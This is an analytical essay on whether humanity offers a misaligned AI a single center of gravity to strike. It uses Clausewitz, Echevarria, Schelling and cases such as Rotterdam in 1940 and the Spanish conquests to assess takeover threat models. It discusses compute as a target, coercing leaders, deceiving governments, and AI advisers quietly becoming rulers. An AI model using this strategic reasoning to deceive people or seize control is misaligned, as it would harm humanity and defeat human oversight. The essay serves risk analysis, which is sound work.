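# Whether humanity offers a misaligned AI a single center of gravity to strike

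## What a center of gravity is, and what it would mean for humanity to have one

In military theory, a center of gravity is the focal point that holds an opponent together, so a blow against it brings down the whole. The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz borrowed the term from mechanics for *On War*, published in 1832, after his death. He had fought in the Napoleonic Wars and seen concentrated blows decide campaigns. Many armed forces still use the concept to plan operations, although officers and scholars disagree about what it means.

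A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. If humanity has a center of gravity, a sufficiently capable misaligned AI might win with a single blow that ends organized resistance, whether that is one battle, strike or seizure or a short coordinated set of them. Otherwise, it would have to defeat many opponents separately or find a way to win without a decisive blow.

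### The attacker and the defender

Humanity is a polycentric opponent, meaning it has many centers of decision and power, none of which commands the rest. Nearly two hundred states make their own decisions about war. Armed forces, firms, local governments and populations within and across those states can also act, or refuse to act, without anyone's permission. This makes humanity bad at coordinating a defense, but it also means that nobody can surrender on everyone's behalf.

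The AI's goal also matters, because takeover and extinction have different requirements. Takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains lasting control over humanity's future against humanity's will, whether or not people die. Extinction means that everyone dies. An AI seeking takeover needs organized resistance to end permanently, but it can leave billions of people alive, including some holdouts, as long as they can't win back control. An AI seeking extinction also has to kill people who never fought and who don't depend on anyone's orders, and the fall of a government does not by itself kill the people it governed. Extinction requires less in one respect, because it leaves no survivors for the AI to keep under control.

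Clausewitz's concept bears mainly on takeover. War, for Clausewitz in *On War*, is an act of violence to compel an enemy to do one's will, and an attacker that wants everyone dead isn't trying to compel anyone to do anything. Nor did he think that overthrowing an enemy always required conquering the whole country. After Napoleon's victory at Austerlitz in 1805, he noted, Austria made peace although Hungary was still intact. A center of gravity matters because it offers this kind of shortcut, in which the undefeated parts give up along with the defeated one. (A surrender could of course be a first step towards extinction, since disarmed people are easier to kill, but the killing would still remain to be done.)

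### The analogy from mechanics

In physics, an object's center of gravity is the point at which the forces of gravity on it can be said to converge. Upsetting that point may make the object lose its balance and fall. The US Army historian Antulio Echevarria, in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity* (2003), thinks that Clausewitz took the idea from lectures by Paul Erman, a physicist who taught at the Prussian war college while Clausewitz was its director. Echevarria also notes that a boomerang's center of gravity lies in the empty space between its arms, so the point need not be part of the object, and that a soldier's center shifts whenever he raises his arms or puts on a rucksack, so a correct calculation can quickly go out of date.

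Clausewitz introduces the analogy in Book VI of *On War*, on defense, while explaining why a commander would divide his forces. He says every victory has a limited sphere of influence. If one victory decided the fate of the enemy's entire army and territory, nobody would need to fight anywhere else. He thinks this is possible only against small, compact states, and practically impossible against a large territory or an alliance of several surrounding states.

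Clausewitz then argues that a blow has the widest effect where the enemy's forces are most concentrated, just as a blow to a body's center of gravity has the greatest effect on the body. The forces of a state or an alliance have a certain unity, which gives them a certain connectivity (*Zusammenhang*), and the analogy applies only where that connectivity exists. Any force in the blow beyond what the connection between the parts can transmit is wasted, "a blow in the air". Coherence is strongest in an army under one general, while the members of an allied army spread over fifty or a hundred miles often share only a political view, and their cohesion is often "quite an illusion".

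In Book VIII, on war plans, Clausewitz moves from armies to whole political systems. He advises the planner to find the center on which everything depends by looking at the dominant conditions on both sides, and he lists where that center tends to lie.

| Kind of opponent | Where Clausewitz puts the center | Nearest counterpart for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler whose power rests on his army (Alexander, Gustavus Adolphus, Charles XII, Frederick the Great) | The army | Many national armies, no common one |
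| A state torn by factions | The capital | Many capitals, no common one |
| A small state that leans on a larger one | The protector's army | None for humanity as a whole, though some states have a protector |
| An alliance | The unity of its interests | A shared interest in not losing control to an AI |
| A popular uprising | The principal leaders and public opinion | Many leaders and many publics |

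The alliance is the closest match, but its common interest is harder to attack than an army, which can lose a battle in an afternoon. An AI might wear that interest down by deceiving some governments or bargaining with others, but this would be a political campaign, probably a long one, and not much like a single blow. So even if humanity's shared interest is a center of gravity in Clausewitz's sense, an attacker may not be able to strike it.

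Clausewitz's best example of an alliance with a more tangible center comes from 1814, when Prussian and Austrian armies were advancing on France. Napoleon first beat the Prussian army under Blücher, then turned on the Austrians under Schwarzenberg and drove them back. Neither victory was complete, and a month later the allies recovered and defeated him. Clausewitz argued that Napoleon should have kept attacking Blücher. Blücher had fewer troops than Schwarzenberg, but he was the more enterprising commander, and the center of gravity lay more with him because he pulled the others in his direction. Clausewitz believed that if Blücher had been decisively beaten, the Austrians would have withdrawn too. Nobody can check this, since Napoleon did not fight that campaign, but it shows that Clausewitz was looking for the part that the others followed, even if another part was bigger.

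### Echevarria's reading

Many English-speaking readers know the concept from Michael Howard and Peter Paret's 1976 translation, where the advice is to trace the enemy's strength back to its "sources". Echevarria checked the German and found that Clausewitz never used the word for "source" when discussing centers of gravity. He reads a center of gravity as a focal point, not a strength, a source of strength or a weakness, though it can be vulnerable to attack. A soldier's strength comes from his muscles, brain and weapons, and his center of gravity matters only because he needs balance to use them. In a longer monograph, Echevarria describes the center as the one element with enough centripetal force to hold the combatant's whole structure together.

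It follows that some opponents have no center of gravity, because their parts hardly connect. A planner therefore has to find out where the connections and gaps are before looking for one. Echevarria gave the example of al-Qaeda, warning that successful operations in Afghanistan might not cause its cells in Europe or Singapore to collapse.

He also limits the concept to wars that aim at the enemy's total defeat. A center of gravity is by definition something whose loss brings total collapse, and a government fighting for limited aims may not want its opponent to collapse. He thinks the concept was misused in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The coalition wanted Iraqi forces out of Kuwait and Iraq's offensive capability reduced, and its planners could have worked directly from those goals. A planner on the ground side later admitted that the regional commander's staff became more focused on identifying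 the center than on deciding what to do with it.

An AI trying to take over would meet this condition, since lasting control over humanity's future is about as total as a war aim can be. An AI with a smaller aim, such as continuing to run or keeping some resources, would be fighting a limited war and would have no particular reason to strike humanity's center of gravity.

*Re-examining the center of gravity* (Šlebir, 2022) compares five modern versions of the concept and reports that rival theorists find Echevarria's too mechanistic, too full of reservations and too narrowly focused on one type of war. The narrow focus is a drawback for a staff officer planning a peacekeeping mission, but it doesn't matter here, because an AI takeover belongs to the type of war Echevarria has in mind.

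Šlebir's other, more serious complaint is that Echevarria defines the center as a point where physical and psychological forces come together, yet identifies al-Qaeda's as its members' shared hatred of apostasy, although the cells had no strong physical link. If a shared attitude is enough, humanity's wish to survive might also qualify, and the connectivity condition looks rather easy to meet. The stricter version seems better, because a shared attitude may explain why scattered groups fight on the same side but gives no reason to expect them all to stop when one of them loses.

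### When many centers reduce to one

Clausewitz wanted planners to trace the enemy's power back to as few centers as possible, ideally one. In the chapter *Plan of War when the Destruction of the Enemy is the Object*, he says that how far this is possible depends on the enemy's political unity and the situation in the theater of war.

Politically, the armies of a single power present no difficulty, and an ally with no interest of its own in the war adds very little. In a coalition, the difficulty depends on how cordial the alliance is. Clausewitz asks in an earlier chapter whether each member has its own interest in the war and its own means of fighting it, or whether the others depend on one member for both.

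The more geography separates armies, the less a defeat of one affects the others. One army in one theater is a unity. If separate armies of different powers share a theater, a decisive blow against one can still bring down the other. Armies in adjoining theaters with no great obstacle between them still influence each other considerably. If neutral territory or high mountains separate the theaters, that influence becomes doubtful. If the theaters lie on opposite sides of the attacker, "almost every trace of connection is at an end".

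By Clausewitz's criteria, humanity is close to the least unified an opponent can be. Its major powers have their own interests and their own means of fighting, several of them are rivals, and their forces are on different continents, separated by oceans.

Clausewitz wrote that there were very few cases in which several centers of gravity could not be reduced to one. In those cases, he said, the attacker faced two or more separate wars, and overthrowing the enemy was generally out of the question because several independent enemies would together be much stronger. That conclusion assumes an attacker of ordinary strength. An AI powerful enough to fight many wars at once would not need a single center to strike.

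The other reason is that distance no longer separates people as it did in 1814. In *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy*, Echevarria (2012) allows that the parts of an opponent may connect politically, ideologically, geographically, electronically or in some other way. Two armies with no shared border or alliance may still rely on the same kinds of chips and networks. This makes compute, the chips and data centers on which AI systems run, a serious candidate for a center. Connectivity could also rise during the conflict. If states responded to an AI threat by pooling their forces under one command, they would fight better but also give the AI more of a center to strike.

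### The "source of strength" definition

US military doctrine defined the concept differently, and by Echevarria's account each service shaped it to fit its own outlook. The Army looked for the enemy's "source of strength", normally a single one. The Marine Corps at first equated centers with key vulnerabilities and later settled on "any important sources of strength". The Air Force saw many critical points it could bomb, and the airpower theorist John Warden saw several centers in every opponent at once. The Joint Staff tried to reconcile the services by defining centers as the characteristics, capabilities or locations from which a force derives its freedom of action, physical strength or will to fight. Echevarria reports that, as of 2011, the official wording was a "source of power" that provides strength, freedom of action or will to act.

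None of these definitions requires the enemy's parts to be connected. Every opponent that can fight has some source of strength, so a planner who looks for one will always find it. Šlebir counts seven kinds of center that modern theorists accept: fielded forces, leadership, industry, infrastructure, population, public opinion and ideology. Theorists disagree about the list. Dale Eikmeier, a US Army colonel, allows only tangible things, which would rule out the common interest that Clausewitz considered the center of an alliance.

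The answer for humanity depends on the definition. Under the doctrinal definition, the US armed forces, the most powerful in the world, are an obvious center of gravity, because humanity would draw much of its physical strength from them in a war against an AI. If they disappeared overnight, the Chinese, Russian and Indian armed forces would still have their weapons, commanders and reasons to fight. Some US allies would be in the position of Clausewitz's small states that depend on a protector, and a few might well give up. Humanity would be much weaker, but most of it could keep resisting. Under Echevarria's definition, then, the US armed forces may be the center of gravity of an alliance but not of humanity.

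Even commanders on the same side disagree when they apply the looser definition. In the Gulf War the commander in chief, Norman Schwarzkopf, named three Iraqi centers (Saddam Hussein, the Republican Guard, and the country's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities), while his air commander, Charles Horner, named twelve. Šlebir describes a similar dispute during NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. Michael Short, who commanded the air forces, wanted to hit electricity, transport, communications and headquarters from the first night. His superior, Wesley Clark, was convinced that the center was the Yugoslav army in and around Kosovo. Each favored the kind of target that his own service prepared to attack, which suggests that the definition was loose enough to fit whatever target they already preferred.

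### The case for dropping the concept

Some writers would abandon the concept of a center of gravity. Šlebir cites critics who say that its definitions contradict each other and that doctrine inflates its importance, who doubt its practical use, and who find the metaphor too mechanical and linear. The political scientist Eliot Cohen has asked why planners should bother with something they may not be able to identify and that may change at any moment. Even Echevarria concludes that the US military would do better to give up the concept than to apply it where it doesn't belong.

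His later article is more critical of Clausewitz himself. Clausewitz gave no objective method for identifying a center and relied instead on a commander's trained judgment. Echevarria complains that nobody has systematically tested the theory despite decades of debate. Planning teams can spend days arguing about the enemy's center, and officers he quotes say the "strongest personality" usually settles the matter.

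These objections are strong against a doctrine that requires every staff to find a center of gravity before planning anything. They are weaker against the question about humanity, which allows the answer that no center exists. But one objection still applies. If attackers with good intelligence have so often failed to agree on an enemy's center, defenders can't be very sure of their own, and failing to find humanity's center is only moderate evidence that none exists.

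### The test

Echevarria's rule of thumb for planners is that looking for a center of gravity is generally fruitless unless a telling blow against one part of an opponent will have the same effect on the rest. The question for any candidate is therefore whether its loss would make the rest of humanity stop resisting or would only hurt people.

A strike can do enormous damage and still only hurt humanity. For a takeover, "the rest" doesn't have to mean every last person, as long as nobody who remains could win back control. The resistance also has to stop for good. Clausewitz told attackers to follow blow with blow so that the enemy never regained its balance. He also told defenders that no state should believe its whole existence depends on one battle, because it can raise fresh forces, the attacker may weaken with time, and help may come from abroad. There is also a middle case, in which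 a state could lose its center of gravity and still fire its remaining weapons. Echevarria compares this to a spider whose legs go on striking after it is dead. Such resistance could end fairly soon and still do the attacker unacceptable damage.

The First World War illustrates what failing the test looks like. Germany was fighting on two fronts and, in Echevarria's view, had to look for two centers of gravity, one Russian and one Anglo-French. Russia made peace in March 1918, which let Germany move troops west. This hurt France and Britain badly, but they kept fighting, and Germany signed an armistice in November.

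## How a single blow ends a war

For a blow against one part of an opponent to end a whole war, it must destroy either the loser's means of fighting or the loser's hope of gaining anything by going on. Someone with the authority to stop the war must then decide to stop it, and soldiers and civilians must obey, including the many whom the blow never touched. Finally, anyone outside the beaten country who fights on must be too weak to reverse the result. When Russia made peace in March 1918, for example, its allies kept fighting.

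### Where the chain breaks

The Romans lost an army to Hannibal at Cannae in 216 BC, but they raised others and eventually won the war. Neil Faulkner explains why in his *Military History Matters* review of *The Allure of Battle*, a 2017 book by the historian Cathal Nolan. Rome had granted citizenship widely, so hundreds of thousands of Italians had a stake in its survival, while Hannibal commanded mercenaries. Rome could have survived several defeats like Cannae, but one would have ended Hannibal's campaign.

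The Soviet Union survived a much larger defeat in September 1941, when German forces encircled Kiev and killed or captured more than 600,000 soldiers. Eric Min, a political scientist at the University of California, counts it in *Words of War* (2025) among the most catastrophic tactical losses the Soviets suffered. But the battle took a month, which Stalin used to build new defenses around Moscow and remobilize his forces.

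A successor may keep fighting even if a blow removes the ruler. At Sedan in 1870 the Prussians captured Napoleon III along with one of his armies, and a new French government fought on. Frank Hoffman, who reviewed Nolan's book for the Modern War Institute, describes months of siege and irregular warfare before Paris capitulated in late January 1871. A new ruler can also make peace quickly. King Charles Albert of Sardinia went into exile in March 1849 after a long run of defeats by Austria. By Min's account, his son took power on 23 March, opened armistice talks three days later and was out of the war by the end of the month.

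American forces overthrew Iraq's government within weeks of invading in 2003, but armed groups that took no orders from it kept fighting for years. In *The Allure of Battle*, a Boston University interview about his book, Nolan calls the race to Baghdad the latest American "short-war delusion".

### Coercion and brute force

In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, which is taking what you want, from coercion, which is making someone give it to you. Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, because it doesn't depend on what the victim decides. Coercion only works on someone who has something to lose, expects more violence, and can avoid it by giving way. A bomb that has already fallen therefore coerces only as evidence that another will fall unless the victim gives way.

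| Link in the chain | Under coercion | Under brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Means or hope | The loser can still fight but expects to gain nothing by it | The loser can no longer fight |
| A decision to stop | Needed | Not needed |
| Obedience | Needed | Not needed, if those who disobey have nothing left to fight with |
| No rescue from outside | Needed | Needed |

Tanzania defeated Uganda in 1979 almost purely by brute force. Min records two failed rounds of talks under the Organization of African Unity. Tanzanian troops then took Kampala and deposed Idi Amin, which ended the war without his agreement.

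Tanzania needed more than five months to win by brute force. Brute force can work in a single blow only if nearly all of the loser's means of fighting are within reach of that blow. Coercion can achieve much more with one strike, because the losing leader can order units the attacker never reached to disarm. A single blow against a large opponent therefore almost always has to work by coercion, even if it begins by destroying something.

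*Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that military officers are uncomfortable with Schelling's vocabulary and that few see killing and dying as just a form of communication. But communication matters more after a single blow than in a long war, because most of the loser's forces will only hear about the defeat from someone else.

It also gives the attacker a reason to leave the enemy's leaders alive. Schelling, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), says that the United States wanted a Japanese government that could still order soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender. Without one, the Americans might have had to defeat each garrison separately. An attacker who kills everyone with the authority to surrender has to rely on brute force for the rest of the war.

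### How often one blow is enough

Nolan argues that a single blow almost never ends a war between major powers. In a note for The Page 99 Test's *Cathal J. Nolan's "The Allure of Battle"* (2017), he describes most major wars as "15-round title fights, not knock-outs". Hannibal, Napoleon and Hitler all won lopsided battles and then lost their wars, as he points out in *Do Generals Matter?* (2019). The winners usually had what he calls strategic depth, which let them absorb repeated defeats while they mobilized their societies and gathered allies. Early victories could even hurt the attacker by provoking other powers into forming a coalition. Losses could also give a country a reason to keep fighting, since people wanted to justify the lives already lost.

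Nolan does accept the possibility of "quick and complete victory if circumstances and events work out just right", as quoted in RealClearHistory's *How Wars Are Won and Lost* (2017).

Some reviewers think Nolan goes too far. Robert Mandel (2018), in *Book Review*, agrees that historians have exaggerated the importance of brilliant battles but says it doesn't follow that attrition decided nearly everything. He complains that Nolan never precisely defines "exhaustion" and tests his thesis mostly with anecdotes. This is a fair objection, because both sides in any long war will be tired by the end. Without a definition, it is hard to think of a long war that would count against his thesis.

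John Peaty (2020), in *Review of The Allure of Battle*, finds the book's argument strong but notes that many historians still consider Marathon, Waterloo and Midway decisive. But a battle can be decisive without ending a war in a single blow. Marathon, by Peaty's account, deterred the Persians for a decade. Japan fought on for three years after Midway. Waterloo comes closest, because Napoleon abdicated four days later, but France had been at war for most of the previous twenty-three years.

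By Peaty's rough count, only two major wars since German unification were as short and sharp as their planners expected, the Six-Day War of 1967 and the Gulf War of 1991. The list depends on what counts as major. India, for example, defeated Pakistan in thirteen days in December 1971. But adding a few more wars would not make such quick victories common.

Nolan's choice of wars is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a general rate. Mandel quotes him as writing about "the biggest wars among the major powers", and a war that ends after one blow is unlikely to become one of the biggest. Hoffman adds that the book concentrates on Europe and land warfare. So Nolan has good evidence that great powers rarely defeat each other quickly, but much less evidence about what happens when a strong state attacks a weak one.

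*Interstate War Battle dataset (1823–2003)* (Min, 2021) records 1,708 battles in 97 wars between states. The two world wars account for about 47 percent of these battles, which leaves an average of nine or ten for each of the other wars. The 92 wars that Min uses in his book lasted about 400 days on average. A few very long wars probably raise both averages, but one battle was clearly not the norm.

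Neither these averages nor a count of the wars with only one recorded battle can show how many wars a single blow ended. The Saudi-Yemeni War of 1934 has a single entry although it lasted two months, and Min warns that English-language documentation of it is limited. He also gives every battle the same weight, so a fight over a minor fort counts as much as the fall of Kiev.

The data are more useful for understanding how a blow leads to a decision to stop fighting. Min found suggestive evidence that new battle outcomes make a negotiated settlement more likely, while stagnation makes one less likely. This fits the theory that wars end when fighting brings the two sides closer to agreeing on who would win. But willingness to talk is a poor sign that the end is near, since only 49 of the 189 periods of negotiation Min identified ended the war.

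### Rotterdam, May 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of extinction risks, uses the Dutch surrender of 1940 to argue that an attacker can gain control of a population by killing a small fraction of it. It says that the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, after which all nine million inhabitants of the Netherlands surrendered because they considered further resistance meaningless. That would be about one death for every 7,800 people.

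The death toll of 1,150 needs correcting because Rotterdam's official list of victims covers more than the main raid of 14 May, which preceded the surrender. DutchNews' *First official list of victims of Rotterdam bombing published after 82 years* (2022) explains that the bombing began on 10 May, the first day of the German invasion. The 14 May raid killed 711 of the people listed. *German and Allied bombing raids on the Netherlands (in numbers)*, from NIOD, the Dutch institute for war documentation, gives a range of 650 to 900 deaths for that raid.

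But the raid came at the end of a five-day campaign. The National Library of the Netherlands' *May days 1940* puts the Dutch dead in the whole campaign at about 2,300 soldiers and 1,500 civilians. That is about one person in 2,400, so the Observatory is still right that the Netherlands surrendered after losing a very small share of its population.

Germany first tried to seize the Dutch center of government by force. Doorman's *Military Operations in the Netherlands from 10th-17th May, 1940* (1944) describes how airborne troops landed around The Hague on the first day and failed to take it. By the morning of 14 May, the main Dutch army had retreated behind flooded land in the west, and German troops had reached the south bank of the river at Rotterdam. Doorman, a colonel on the Dutch General Staff, argues that the position on the ground gave no immediate reason to surrender. He was writing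 for a government in exile that wanted its army to look unbeaten, so readers should discount this claim somewhat. Even he concedes that the air force had practically ceased to exist and that the anti-aircraft guns were running short of ammunition.

That morning the Germans threatened to destroy Rotterdam and Utrecht from the air, and other towns later, unless resistance ceased. The bombers reached Rotterdam at about half past one, while the Dutch were still negotiating, according to Joods Monument's *Bombardment of Rotterdam*. According to NIOD, the Germans had already cancelled the raid. Whether or not they meant to strike at that moment, the destruction made their threat to Utrecht very easy to believe, though it did little to reduce the Dutch army's ability to fight.

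Doorman thinks the Dutch might have defied the threat if there had been any prospect of help. Their allies, who were fighting in Belgium and northern France, could not spare a single aircraft. The lack of outside help was therefore part of why the Dutch lost hope.

The Dutch government had moved to England and left the defense to General Henri Winkelman, the commander-in-chief. On the afternoon of 14 May, he decided to capitulate. In a radio speech that evening, he told the population that he represented the government in the country and so had both the right and the duty to decide. His troops obeyed and laid down their arms, including men on the eastern front who had taken up new positions only that morning. The next day Winkelman told them he knew they would have gone on fighting if he had demanded it.

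One general, Winkelman, concluded that resistance was meaningless, and an army that could still fight obeyed him. The country's nine million people did not each have to reach the same conclusion. If the Germans had killed Winkelman in the raid, or if the government had taken his authority to surrender with it to London, the same bombs might have had a slower and messier result.

The capitulation did not end the war for all Dutch forces. Winkelman excluded the southwestern province of Zeeland, where Dutch and French troops resisted for a few more days. The surrender also did not cover the part of the navy under the separate Commander of the Naval Forces. On 14 May the Dutch transferred all the ships at the Den Helder naval base to his command, with orders to sail to England. Time's 1940 report *World War* notes that most of the navy was in the Dutch East Indies anyway and was still in the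 war. The United Press Association's 16 May dispatch, *Netherlands Surrender*, carried the headline "State of war continues".

The government in exile kept fighting from London. Some of the soldiers who escaped through Zeeland, Belgium and France reached England, where they and recruits from elsewhere formed the Princess Irene Brigade. According to Doorman, trainee airmen from Zeeland also helped keep a Dutch bomber squadron flying with the Royal Air Force. The East Indies stayed under the exiled government, which declared war on Japan in December 1941 and lost most of the colony to a Japanese invasion by March 1942. Germany held most of the Netherlands until it lost the wider war in 1945.

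### Was control cheap?

The Dutch case supports part of the Observatory's argument. An attacker can gain control of a country while nearly all of its people are still alive and most have never faced an enemy soldier. The occupation that followed also supports the argument. Winkelman had surrendered to save civilians, but the surrender left the occupiers free to decide who would live. The Germans and their collaborators deported and murdered more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, many times the number of people who had died in the fighting.

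However, the ratio of deaths to population is a poor measure of what it takes to gain control of a country. It leaves out the size of the attacking force. Doorman estimates that the campaign occupied at least 250,000 German soldiers for nine days or more, including time to regroup. The ratio also leaves out the deaths that the Dutch avoided by surrendering. Winkelman was weighing the destruction of several large cities against an occupation, and the 711 people killed on 14 May mattered to his decision mainly because he believed that thousands more would follow.

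Other countries have fought on after much heavier losses. At Kiev, the Soviet Union lost soldiers equal to about 0.3 percent of its population, more than twenty times the share that the Observatory calculates for Rotterdam. The Observatory says there are many other historical examples, but a list of countries that gave up quickly can't show how large a loss makes a country surrender unless it also includes those that kept fighting.

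The biggest weakness of Rotterdam as an example is that Germany never gained lasting control. It occupied the Netherlands, but the Dutch state survived abroad with ships, money, colonies and powerful allies. The Dutch couldn't have freed themselves, and if Britain had also made peace in 1940, the occupation might have lasted for generations. Rotterdam is therefore good evidence that a blow can make one small country stop fighting at home, but its support for the idea that a blow can settle a war while others are still fighting is rather weak.

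### Conditions for a quick defeat

Single blows have ended wars when the loser was brittle or isolated, or when the winner had limited aims, and most reliably when these conditions came together. A brittle state depends on one ruler, court or army for its power to resist, and can't rebuild that power quickly once it is gone. The Inca empire was brittle in this way, and a small Spanish force captured its emperor in 1532. Brittleness makes a state easier to defeat by brute force, because its means of resistance are concentrated in one place, and can make it easier to coerce if everyone is used to obeying the same person.

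A loser can decide to stop fighting more easily when the winner's aims are limited, because it will survive and keep most of what it values. Austria, for example, made peace with Prussia within weeks of losing the battle of Königgrätz in 1866. But the loser has to believe that the aims are limited, and it can be wrong about what will follow a surrender, as the Dutch were.

A loser is isolated when nobody is willing and able to come to its aid. Isolation can be temporary. The Netherlands had allies for the next five years, but it was isolated during the five days in which Winkelman had to decide whether to surrender, and that was long enough for Germany to conquer it.

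## Brittle states and many capitals

In the fourth chapter of *The Prince*, which he wrote around 1513, the Florentine diplomat Niccolò Machiavelli tried to explain why some states are brittle. Alexander the Great had conquered the Persian Empire in a few years and died soon afterwards. Machiavelli wondered why the Persians didn't rebel then, and found his answer in how their kings had governed.

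Some rulers, he says, govern like the Ottoman sultan, through servants they appoint and move around as they like. Others, like the king of France, share the country with barons who have inherited lands and subjects of their own. The sultan's realm is hard to conquer, because there are no barons to invite an invader in, the ministers are difficult to bribe, and a minister who takes a bribe can't bring the people over with him. But an invader who beats the army so badly that the sultan can't replace it has only the ruling family to fear, since nobody else has a following. In France an invader can always find a discontented baron to let him in, but afterwards the surviving barons lead one revolt after another, and he is "unable either to satisfy or exterminate them".

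Machiavelli thought Persia resembled the sultan's realm, while Spain, Gaul and Greece under the Romans resembled France. Those countries kept rebelling until their people had forgotten the old principalities. He concluded that how easily a conqueror holds a country depends more on the country than on the conqueror's ability.

This fits Clausewitz's idea of connectivity quite well. The sultan's servants are connected mainly through the sultan, so when he and his army are gone they have nobody to rally around. (Prussia was brittle mainly because of its army, and most of its fortresses surrendered within weeks of the army's defeat in 1806.) But Machiavelli's chapter is short, and he chose his own examples. Alexander spent nearly three years fighting local leaders in Central Asia after the Persian king Darius died.

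The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a better test of Machiavelli's theory. The two largest took place after he wrote, so he can't have fitted the theory to them, and the same attacker met peoples with very different kinds of government.

### The capture of Atahualpa

The Inca empire resembled Machiavelli's realm with one master. Its emperor appointed the provincial governors and resettled whole communities, although many local lords kept their rank under him. In the 1520s an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac, and two of his sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, fought a civil war over the succession. Atahualpa had just won the war when Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers.

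Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, retells what followed in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Pizarro promised that he came in peace, so Atahualpa let him approach. When they met in the town of Cajamarca, the Spaniards ambushed the emperor's retinue and took him hostage. His nearby army vastly outnumbered them but backed away. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, guesses that the unfamiliar weapons frightened the soldiers and that they didn't want to risk the emperor's life.

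Atahualpa kept giving orders during eight months of captivity, and his subjects obeyed. They collected a huge ransom in gold and silver, and on his orders they killed Huáscar. The Spaniards then executed Atahualpa anyway, allied with some Inca leaders and took the capital, Cuzco.

Atahualpa's capture paralyzed the army that could have destroyed Pizarro, but it did not end organized resistance. The Spaniards ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and led a large revolt in 1536. According to Kokotajlo, Manco wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. He withdrew to the mountains, where a small Inca state survived until the Spaniards captured and executed his son Túpac Amaru in 1572.

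So forty years passed between the blow and the end of resistance. Machiavelli's theory explains this fairly well, since he warned that a conqueror would still have to fear the ruler's family, to which both Manco and Túpac Amaru belonged. His theory is worse at explaining how the Spaniards got in. He expected a realm with one master to unite against an invader, but the civil war had left many discontented Incas whom Pizarro could use. Pizarro entered the empire as easily as a country of barons, and after 1536 he and his successors held most of it as if it had always had a single master. An Inca empire at peace, under an emperor with an undisputed heir, might have been much less brittle.

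### Peoples without one ruler

The Aztec empire was looser than the Inca one. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, collected tribute from many city-states, most of which kept their own rulers. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage, and governed the city through him for some months. Then the inhabitants rebelled, Moctezuma died, and the Aztecs chose a new emperor and drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses. Cortés came back with an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies and took the city in 1521 after a long siege. He succeeded by recruiting the discontented after seizing the ruler had failed, as Machiavelli would have expected in a country of barons. Spain then held central Mexico fairly securely for three centuries, although Machiavelli would have expected many revolts.

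The Maya had no emperor for the Spaniards to seize. In the highlands of Guatemala, the Spaniards defeated the K'iche' kingdom in 1524 and burned its kings, but their allies, the neighboring Kaqchikel, soon rebelled and fought until 1530. More than a dozen small states shared the Yucatán peninsula. Francisco de Montejo invaded it in 1527 and again in 1531, and had to withdraw both times. His son founded a Spanish capital there in 1542 and then had to put down a general revolt. The last independent Maya kingdom, that of the Itza, held out in the forests to the south until 1697.

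The Mapuche of southern Chile had no kings. They lived in self-governing kin groups that chose a leader when they went to war. The Spaniards killed one war leader, Lautaro, in 1557 and executed another, Caupolicán, the next year, but the Mapuche chose new ones. In 1598 the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor of Chile, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who as a young officer had captured Túpac Amaru. The Spaniards then abandoned their towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 they accepted the river as a border. The Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied their land between 1861 and 1883.

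| People | Who held power | What an early blow achieved | End of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inca | One emperor and his governors | Capture of Atahualpa (1532) paralyzed his army | 1572 |
| Aztecs | A dominant city and its tributaries | Capture of Moctezuma (1519) controlled the capital for some months | 1521 |
| Maya | Many separate kingdoms | Defeat of the K'iche' (1524) left the other kingdoms independent | 1697 |
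| Mapuche | Kin groups with chosen war leaders | Deaths of Lautaro and Caupolicán (1557–58) did not stop the war | 1883, to Chile |

Spain gained less by removing a leader when the defenders depended less on one ruler. How long they stayed independent is harder to interpret. The Aztecs fell within about two years, long before the last of the Incas, even though the Incas were more centralized. The Itza and the Mapuche lived in places that were hard to reach and offered little gold, so Spain had less reason to keep trying. The Mapuche also learned from the war, and within a few decades they were fighting on horseback.

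Having many centers didn't save most of the Maya either. Their kingdoms were small and had no common defense, so Spain could take them one at a time. But having many centers did make their defeat very slow, which matters for an AI takeover because a slow defeat gives survivors time to learn about the attacker and find help.

### The conquistadors as precedents for AI

Kokotajlo draws a more worrying lesson from the same conquests, arguing against the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles, his enemies had more cannon than he did.

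All three conquerors knew little about the places they invaded and had enemies on their own side. Cortés was defying his superiors and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Pizarro's men ended up fighting each other.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology was only part of the explanation. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home, and he doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the other factor was strategic and diplomatic skill. The Spaniards knew when they could break their word and how to win allies, while the local rulers badly misjudged them.

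An AI with a modest advantage of the same kind might therefore take over without any miraculous new technology. It might not fight humans directly. Kokotajlo suggests that a human faction with AI advisers could defeat the others, and that by the end the advisers could be the real rulers, using the humans who obeyed them to suppress those who didn't.

#### Disease

The most common objection is that the conquests succeeded mainly because of epidemics. Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had already made much progress before smallpox reached Mexico, that it struck his local allies as well as his enemies, and that he still had to fight his way into Tenochtitlan against a very large army. Plague played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo also argues that even a 90 percent loss of strength would have left the defenders far stronger than the invaders on paper.

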